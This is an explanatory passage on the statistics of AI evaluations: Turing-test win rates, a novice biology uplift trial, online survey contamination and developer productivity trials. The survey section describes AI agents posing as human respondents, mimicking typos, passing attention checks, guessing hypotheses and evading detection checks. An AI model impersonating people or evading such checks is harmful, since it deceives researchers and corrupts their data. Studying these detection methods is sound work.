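A win rate near 50% can result from opposite tendencies among interrogators that cancel out, even in a study with a weak control and a large sample. Suppose half of the interrogators know a trick that lets them identify the machine 80% of the time, while the other half find it so charming that they pick it over the real person 80% of the time. The machine's overall win rate is 50%, even though every interrogator can tell it from a person. Both groups may still catch ELIZA easily, and with 1,000 games the equivalence test will succeed too.

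If the researchers know what distinguishes the two kinds of interrogator, they can compare their win rates. If not, they can have each interrogator judge the same machine several times. With four judgments each, 12.5% of people who guess would get all four right or all four wrong, compared with 41% of the interrogators in this example.

In the three-party experiments, LLaMa with the persona won 56% of its 247 games, and UC San Diego's announcement described LLaMa as statistically indistinguishable from the humans it competed with. But the pooled rate is at the edge of significance (p of about 0.05), and it combines a 45% win rate with undergraduates and a 65% win rate with Prolific workers. That 19-point difference (95% interval 7 to 32 points, p = 0.002) is hard to explain by chance.

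The 56% therefore describes neither group and depends on how many people the researchers happened to recruit from each. If undergraduates had played about three quarters of the games, the same two win rates would have produced a pooled figure of 50%, and LLaMa would have looked like a perfect imitation.

The data don't show that undergraduates could identify LLaMa. They chose it as the human 45% of the time, with an interval from 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.08 for the test of whether this rate is below 50%, which suggests a nearly significant result, but their z of −0.96 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.17. The data do show that Prolific workers preferred LLaMa to real people and that undergraduates did not share this preference, or not to the same degree. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two groups also had different human witnesses and partly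 different prompts.

Jones and Bergen had planned the two populations as separate studies, which makes this comparison more trustworthy than one that researchers find by searching.

Effects can also cancel within a single judge. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed human and AI judges two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a language model. Half the time they asked which answer was the AI's, and half the time which was the human's. When GPT-4 judged its own answers against people's, it tended to pick the longer answer whichever author the question named. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a highly informative clue, but picking the longer answer was the wrong strategy when the question asked for the human's. Its *d*′ was 0.79 for finding the AI's answer and −1.11 for finding the human's. These average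 to −0.16, which could be misread as an inability to tell the answers apart.

GPT-4 also tended to choose the answer shown first. A test with two witnesses removes the bias towards "human" but not a preference for one position. Zhao and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so they could separate that preference from skill.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

Judges may score near chance because there are no clues or because the judges miss them. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having 3,824 people each judge a single pair. They also measured 12 features of every answer, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the author from those features.

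People were clearly above chance with GPT-4's answers, with a *d*′ of 1.36 when they looked for the AI and 1.10 when they looked for the human. These values fell to 0.77 and 0.27 with GPT-5's answers. (They come from choices between two texts and run higher than *d*′ for single witnesses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.34 above.) The classifier's accuracy fell much less, from 98.3% to 92.5%. GPT-5's answers still differed measurably from people's, mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but people made little use of those clues. They continued to rely on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but not GPT-5's. GPT-5 as a judge did use the right clues, and reached a *d*′ of about 2 on both questions.

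The wording of the question also mattered. Although picking either answer identifies the other, people were considerably more accurate when asked which answer was GPT-5's than when asked which was the human's, the question most Turing tests use.

The result can't be carried over directly to a live Turing test. Nobody had told the models to imitate a person, and a model instructed to make typing errors would have removed one of the best clues. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which the human judges never saw. But the experiment does show that people can miss differences that a classifier can detect. A near-chance result in a Turing test with untrained interrogators therefore supports only the claim that people can't tell the difference. To support the claim that there is no difference to detect, researchers would need to show that trained people and good classifiers also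 stay near chance.

### What a win rate of 73% means

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in 185 of 254 three-party games (73%, 95% interval 67% to 78%). If they had perceived no difference between it and the real people, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they must have noticed something and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of the games.

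Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the human witnesses. Its win rate corresponds to a *d*′ of −0.86, about two and a half times as far from zero as GPT-4's 0.34 in 2024, though the format had changed.

Jones and Bergen recognize the paradox and explain that interrogators compare a witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit the idea of a person better than many people do. They also argue that a win rate above 50% shouldn't count as a failure. People differ in how human they seem in a text chat, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might win regularly too.

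GPT-4.5's 73% win rate doesn't show that it behaved unlike any human, since a witty, relaxed person might also beat other people 73% of the time. But interrogators could tell that person from the average witness too, so the comparison doesn't make GPT-4.5 strictly indistinguishable from people. Whether GPT-4.5 falls within the human range depends on how much individual people vary, which the experiments don't reveal because each participant was a witness in only four rounds. Researchers could find out by sometimes pairing two human witnesses without telling the interrogator, and having each witness play many rounds.

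Jones and Bergen suggest a related experiment, with an arm in which people are also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. People given those instructions might have matched GPT-4.5. This arm would show how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from the role and how much from playing it well.

### Two readings of "passing"

On the looser reading, a machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the real person. Being chosen as the human more often than real people are is then a stronger success, and Jones and Bergen test it as a stronger hypothesis. On the strict reading, a machine passes only if interrogators can't tell it from a person. A rate far above 50% is then as much a failure as a rate far below, because in both cases interrogators can distinguish the two, even if they mislabel them.

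The two readings correspond to a non-inferiority test and an equivalence test. The table applies both tests to the three-party results with a margin of 10 points. Jones and Bergen did not register this margin. The intervals are calculated as if all games were independent.

| Machine and participants | Win rate | 90% interval | Shown to be above 40%? | Shown to be between 40% and 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
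| GPT-4.5 with persona, undergraduates | 69% | 62–77% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, Prolific | 76% | 70–81% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, undergraduates | 45% | 37–53% | No | No |
| LLaMa with persona, Prolific | 65% | 58–71% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 59% | 53–66% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, 15 minutes | 56% | 49–62% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific | 42% | 33–51% | No | No |
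| LLaMa without persona, Prolific | 47% | 37–57% | No | No |

All eight results pass by Jones and Bergen's own criterion, because none is significantly below 50%. Five also pass the non-inferiority test, which a small sample can't help a machine pass. None passes the equivalence test. GPT-4.5 with the persona fails it because its win rate was too high, with both intervals entirely above 60%. Most of the others had too few games to tell whether they were equivalent.

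The looser reading is right for questions about deception. Someone who wants to know whether strangers online will catch a chatbot has no reason to care that it seems more human than real people do, and on this reading the evidence for GPT-4.5 is strong. The strict reading matters for claims that machine conversation has become the same as human conversation. In the abstract of their 2025 conference paper, Jones and Bergen allow for this disagreement by writing that GPT-4 passed "on some interpretations". Researchers can preregister which interpretation a study will use, along with the margin and the number of games it requires.

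## What can be learned when almost nobody succeeds?

An uplift trial can miss a real benefit if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails. Even considerable help from an AI system could leave nearly all participants short of the goal, so the arms would look alike. Researchers call this a *floor effect*. One occurred in 2025 in the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

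*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with the practical work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Earlier public studies of such hands-on work had been very small or short.

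The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Participants worked on their own in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, all with low-risk materials: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

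All participants had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. In the internet arm, the researchers blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, messaging and email. Four of the 76 people in that arm later admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms using random numbers from a public "randomness beacon", which the US standards institute NIST runs and regularly updates. The researchers had registered in advance which times they would take the numbers from, and they published the assignment program. Outsiders can therefore check the assignment, and nobody could have generated several assignments and kept the one that put the most promising people in the AI arm.

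Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who assessed their work did not know who had one. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing. This blinding became especially important because the researchers changed some of their standards during the study.

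### Which changes to the plan matter?

The researchers registered the trial before participants began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the start but before *unblinding*, when they learned which results came from which arm. They also made four notable changes.

| Change | When | Likely effect on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An easier liquid-handling standard for moving on to later tasks | Day 2 | More people in both arms could attempt the core tasks |
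| A lower minimum amount of DNA | Before anyone submitted a sample | Small, because the original amount did not suit the kits provided |
| An exact statistical test instead of an approximate one | Before unblinding | None |
| A virus standard one fifth as high | After the trial, before unblinding | Possibly more successes |

The new test is the right choice when very few people succeed, but it did not change the conclusion here. It gives a p-value of 0.76, and the approximate test would have given about 0.64.

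The virus standard matters more because it helps determine who counts as a success. The researchers explain that they could give participants only small amounts of DNA, so they set the new standard at a level their own staff could reach. They knew by then that few people had succeeded, but not which arm those people were in. If AI made no difference, the successes under any standard chosen without that knowledge would still be divided between the arms by chance, so the change could not have raised the risk of a false positive. If they had made the change after unblinding, they could have picked the standard that favored the result they wanted.

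The change altered what counted as success. In the AI arm, 14 people met the new virus standard, but only 10 reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress toward it. This is possible because the two criteria measure different things, but the final goal had apparently become easier than the milestone. Reporting the result under both standards would show how much it depended on the change.

### What the interval excludes

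Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This interval excludes a tripling of novices' success rate, but not a doubling or a fall of three quarters. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a risk ratio of 2.15, which is inside the interval.

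The result excludes much more when measured in percentage points, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The AI arm's rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher, which rules out the 21.6-point gain the researchers had assumed.

Which scale is more useful depends on the question. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of such novices to finish this work in eight weeks. But the primary outcome provides little evidence about the ratio, which matters more to someone worried about a very large number of people trying, because doubling a small success rate doubles the number who succeed.

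### How the trial lost its power

The researchers had used pilot simulations of each task to calculate that 75 people per arm would give 90% power. The table compares their assumptions with what happened.

| Task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
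| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers were nearly right about how hard it would be to grow cells without AI, but the other two tasks were far harder than they expected. They had also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, the one task where the AI arm did slightly worse than the arm without AI.

Requiring success at several tasks pushes the success rate toward zero. If success at each task were independent, the three observed rates in the internet arm would give a combined rate of 1.2%. The actual rate was 6.6% because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Five of the nine people who produced the virus (56%) had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole arm.

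At such low rates, even a large relative benefit is hard to detect. With five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. That estimate seems too high, because the exact test is stricter than the approximate one and would have had about 24% power. Detecting a doubling of the odds with the planned 90% power would take roughly 440 people per arm, almost six times as many as took part.

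The researchers conclude that they needed a larger pilot to estimate how many novices would succeed, or more time for participants to finish. Either would have helped more than a modest increase in recruitment.

### What the single tasks show

Floor effects were not a problem for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. The difference of 13.6 points has an interval from −1.8 to 28.1 and a p-value of 0.059. That p-value is one-sided because the researchers had registered a test only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for AI making people worse, would give roughly 0.1. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit.

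Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment, since people may have left the two arms for different reasons. Growing cells was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing multiple outcomes, so the chance of at least one false positive among the four is higher than 5%.

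People in the AI arm also learned to grow cells about six days sooner on average (33 days compared with 39, p = 0.02). This calculation counts people who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days. Part of the six-day difference therefore reflects the AI arm's higher success rate, so the difference isn't independent evidence that AI made people faster. No other task showed a clear difference in average completion time.

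### Credit for partial progress

If few people finish a task, researchers can measure how far everyone got. Hong and colleagues had registered one milestone for each of the last four tasks:

- **Growing cells:** 75% of the AI arm and 64% of the internet arm reached the milestone.
- **Assembling DNA:** 29% and 24%.
- **Producing the virus:** 13% in both arms.
- **Measuring RNA:** 18% and 9%.

None of these differences was statistically significant, but three of the four favored AI. The researchers then divided the same tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their statistical model estimated a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people reach a later step.

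A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. The count also depends on how researchers divide the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports a lead on 16 of 17 steps.

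Some of the steps are weak signs of progress. The first step in each task was the participant's report of having started, which blinded assessors can't verify. For producing the virus, the researchers replaced the registered milestone, on which the arms had tied, with an easier intermediate step. People with AI were quicker to request materials for assembling DNA, but they requested the correct ones at a similar rate to people without it.

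A later reanalysis shows how much a success rate can depend on the definition of a step. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the AI arm. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials for assembling DNA, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and went on to use those. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people in the AI arm completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

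The original count suggested that most people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. The new count suggests that many failed earlier, at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave them wrong advice. But it still doesn't show whether AI helped or hurt compared with the internet alone, because that comparison would require recoding both arms the same way.

### Pooling the tasks after the fact

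Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so results from easier tasks help to estimate its effect on harder ones. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% Bayesian interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

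For the three core tasks together, the model estimates an uplift of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), and Active Site presents this range, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4, as its best estimate. The range is much narrower than the registered interval of 0.24 to 2.62 because the model uses information from the other results. The narrower range is only as trustworthy as the assumption that a benefit in growing cells makes a benefit in assembling DNA more likely, and the observed effects on those two tasks were in opposite directions.

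The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people succeeded. They selected it from four versions by comparing how well each predicted held-out data, which is a better rule than choosing the largest effect, and the other versions gave broadly similar overall estimates. But they could also have left out the warm-up task, weighted the tasks differently or pooled the milestones instead. Readers therefore have to consider which other analyses the researchers might have reported, which they don't have to do for the registered primary outcome.

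The pooled estimate and the step analysis are therefore good reasons to expect a modest benefit, but they don't confirm one. A repeat of the trial could test for that benefit by preregistering the same steps and the same model.

### Forecasts made before the results

A null result can look obvious in hindsight, so Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the outcome was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

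The median forecast was that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. Each group of forecasters was small, so the ranking is uncertain.

These forecasts make the result more informative than its p-value suggests. The 95% interval for novices' success rate in the AI arm runs from about 2% to 13%, which clearly contradicts the median forecast of 27%. The forecasters also expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and the risk ratio doesn't rule that out.

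Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that experts had disagreed for years about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI. The trial measured this baseline, so a future finding that AI adds 15 percentage points, for example, would be easier to interpret.

Parry and colleagues had also asked the 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may explain part of the change. A small revision seems reasonable either way, because the trial covered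 only one of the many things such an outbreak would depend on.

The forecasters also said in advance how they would respond to other results. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Recording these answers makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later.

### Trials with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models as of early December 2026. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence about physical laboratory work, and contrasts its result with the much larger uplift that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based biology tasks.

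Some indirect evidence suggests that a repeat would turn out differently. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. These improvements remove one known obstacle, but the study tested the models' advice rather than people using it in a laboratory.

Outside biology, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to avoid a floor effect by using a graded outcome. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, and even a small gain in speed counted. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no arm without AI, so this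 figure measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one.

Biologists can't always replace success with a graded score, because a half-built virus may be useless, but they can use the 2025 success rates to plan a better trial. A repeat with the same number of people would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 25%. But after learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial of this size that counts only complete successes will probably find no significant difference either.

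## Who should take part, and how far do the results carry?

Most of the novices in the 2025 biology trial were undergraduates, and people of other ages or backgrounds might have had different success rates. The choice of participants changed one result in Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing tests, where GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with Prolific workers but not with students.

### Students and Prolific workers

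All six machines in the five-minute experiments had lower win rates with students than with Prolific workers. Across all games, students picked the real person 61% of the time and Prolific workers 47%, a gap far too large to be explained by chance.

Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared local knowledge, such as the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. But the researchers had given the models some of it, including the current psychology courses. The students' advantage also wasn't limited to questions about campus. They were more accurate than the Prolific workers with all but one of the strategies that both groups used. Students asked more logic and math questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo.

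The two groups may also have differed in attention, since students took part for course credit and Prolific workers for money. If the Prolific workers paid less attention, they would have guessed more often, which could explain why ELIZA did better with them. But guessing can't explain why LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games with them, because it could not have lifted the win rate past 50%.

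The students may also have been more convincing witnesses, since changing the population in a three-party test changes the human witnesses as well as the interrogators. The students were 21 on average, about the age of the young person in the persona prompt, and the Prolific workers were 39. Researchers could separate these explanations by having students question Prolific workers and Prolific workers question students. If the students' advantage came from knowing the same campus, it would disappear in both pairings.

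Even with their advantages, students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time, so the finding that people mistake this system for a human holds in both populations.

### What predicted accuracy

Few of the traits recorded in exit surveys predicted how well people identified machines. Older interrogators were less accurate in the 2024 experiment, but age did not predict accuracy in any of the three later ones, and neither did knowledge of language models or frequent use of chatbots. Accuracy was related to gender and to opinions about how intelligent AI is among Prolific workers in the five-minute experiment, but not among students. Students who thought they had done well tended to be right, whereas Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

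These null results are weak evidence that the traits don't matter, because four verdicts are a very rough measure of a person's skill. Suppose people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The trait's correlation with accuracy measured over four verdicts would be only about 0.19, and an experiment with 158 people would miss it a third of the time. The 15-minute experiment, in which 205 participants gave only two verdicts each, would miss it about half the time.

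### Would experts do better?

Nobody knows yet whether experts would identify the machines that students and Prolific workers mistook for humans. Jones and Bergen leave three variations to future work: recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for accuracy, and letting them practice with feedback. There is some reason to expect better accuracy, because players on the 2023 website improved with practice, and the interrogators who tried jailbreaks or typed nonsense were the most accurate.

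Some critics don't accept that a machine has passed the Turing test until tougher judges have tested it, and others want longer conversations. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with every candidate.

Turing's prediction was about an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning, so the existing experiments are a fair test of it. The critics' objection does hold for the stronger claim that nobody can tell a machine from a human, because one person who reliably can would refute it.

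Finding such a person takes two stages, for the same reason that choosing the best of ten prompts does. If 284 people guessed at random in four games each, about 18 would get all four right, so researchers would have to test the best performers again on fresh games. Someone whose true accuracy against a particular machine is 80% needs about 20 games for an 80% chance of scoring significantly above 50%. With five-minute conversations, that would take less than two hours once the expert had agreed to come.

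### Are online participants paying attention, and are they people?

Online platforms supply participants quickly, but researchers can't see who is at the keyboard. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money. He found Facebook posts offering to sell worker accounts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

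Repeat participation is a problem even when everyone is honest. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that open online panels depend on professional respondents, who take many surveys and may differ from other people. In a Turing test, respondents who have taken part before may also have learned what to look for.

Participants may also let a chatbot write their answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of its Prolific participants copied or pasted text on one open-ended question. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone gave it to a chatbot, so the rate of AI use may have been lower.

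Westwood showed that a program can take a whole survey without a person. He built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that played a character with a given age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless participants. It answered 30% of questions about state capitals correctly when playing people who hadn't finished high school, and 95.5% when playing people with a postgraduate degree. The agent could also guess the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it, which is a much more serious problem for an experiment than random noise.

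Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that checks devices and tracks behavior over many studies. They also point out that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test the agent. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is reasonable. Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do in a survey, but estimating how many agents actually take part requires a different study.

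Two such studies found that the answer depends mainly on the platform. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, AI probably wrote fewer than 1% of responses in every sample except MTurk's, where it probably wrote about 16%. The flagged answers were worse than those of real chatbots, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the tool.

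Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and tried 12 checks on 211 people whom they had met in person. Only five checks caught many agents while flagging hardly any of these people:

- a record of typing rhythm and pasting
- a question that AI answers suspiciously well
- two kinds of instruction in transparent text, which only a program would read
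- reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behavior looks

Of the other seven, some caught almost no agents, and more than 16% of the real people failed the rest.

| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five checks |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
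| MTurk | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

If the checks catch every agent, the true share of agents on Prolific is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. But the difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not significant, and some people who failed may only have pasted text or looked up an answer.

The checks work less well against someone who knows them. An expert who knew all of them built an agent that was never caught by the four it attempted. It did not try to evade reCAPTCHA because of browsers' terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. That should discourage anyone who wants the money, but not someone who wants to distort the result. For this reason, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their checks.

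Contamination on this scale could not have produced the Turing test results. Suppose 6% of the Prolific workers had been agents that always picked the machine as the human when they were interrogators and always lost to it when they were witnesses. This would have affected about 12% of the games, and GPT-4.5 with the persona would still have won about 72% of the rest, compared with 75.5% overall. The student experiment adds a further safeguard because its participants came from a university's own subject pool.

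### Experienced programmers who got slower

Results for beginners may not apply to professionals, who can be harder to recruit than survey takers. In the best-known trial of professionals, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

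The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Fixing the list of tasks beforehand mattered because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer with AI may write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into several. The tasks assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, so the raw averages showed a 34% slowdown. The forecasts let the researchers correct for this difference in difficulty.

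Becker and colleagues contrast this slowdown with an earlier experiment in which programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. The participants, the task and the AI all differed, so the comparison can't show which difference reversed the effect. Within the trial, AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and said that it lacked their unwritten knowledge of their own code. This fits the idea that AI helps people less when they are already experts in a project, but 16 developers are too few to establish it.

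### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, often with newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out much of a task on their own.

| Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
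| Returning developers (10) | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers (47) | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these new figures unreliable, because more developers than before declined to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

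A trial underestimates the average time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of those 30 tasks, the measured saving will be about 19%, and if the developer withholds all 30, it will be 10%. The comparison remains fair for the tasks that enter the trial, but they are no longer a typical sample of the developer's work.

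Dropping a task after assignment is a bigger problem because it makes the two arms different. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 8, and AI halves both times. The average is 5 hours without AI and 2.5 with it, a saving of 50%. If developers abandon half of the 8-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 4 hours and the saving appears to be 37.5%.

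METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible, but the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, they predicted fairly well how long tasks would take but were wrong about whether AI would help. Some of the withheld tasks may have been ones where AI only felt faster. The lower pay probably also deterred some people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any single task took.

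Each remedy METR is considering has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules, but higher pay is more expensive. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial removes the reason to hold back particular tasks. However, even more people may refuse to join, and the trial needs more participants for the same statistical power. Fixed tasks prevent developers from choosing what to work on, but make the trial less realistic. METR's later pilot used a fixed task and gave both arms an AI model, so nobody had to work without one.

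### Stand-ins for people who can't be recruited

Researchers who study AI misuse can't recruit attackers, the people they are most interested in. Paskov and colleagues found that such studies rely instead on students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers.

These differences can bias the result in either direction. A real attacker may be more persistent than a student on a summer project, or have money to hire help, but would also have to work in secret. Researchers can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of, but they can't do this for kinds of people the sample doesn't include at all.

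The average result also reveals little about rare individuals. If one novice in a thousand has an unusual talent for laboratory work, an AI arm of 77 people has a 7% chance of including at least one. The choice of task also limits how far the results carry because, as one of the interviewees pointed out, finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

Another suggestion from the interviews was to ask subject experts and decision-makers, before the study begins, how well the participants and tasks represent the real threat. If they also record what each possible result would imply about that threat, they can't easily change their minds about the participants and tasks after seeing the data.

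### Skill at using AI

Uplift depends on how well people use the system, which can change while the system stays the same. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Trials usually measure what today's users can do with a model, which may underestimate what people will be able to do with it by the end of its life. Companies need to know the latter when deciding whether to release the model.

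Researchers can test participants' skill before assignment and balance it between the arms, or train everyone first, as the biology trial did for four hours. Brief training may not be enough to show what practiced users could do. In METR's first trial, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, and the AI tools slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't. Either practice didn't help with those tools, or it takes longer than that to help.

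Skill at working *without* AI may change as well. A developer in the second trial compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people lose practice, they will do worse in the control condition, and measured uplift will grow even if neither the AI nor their use of it has improved.

### How quickly results age

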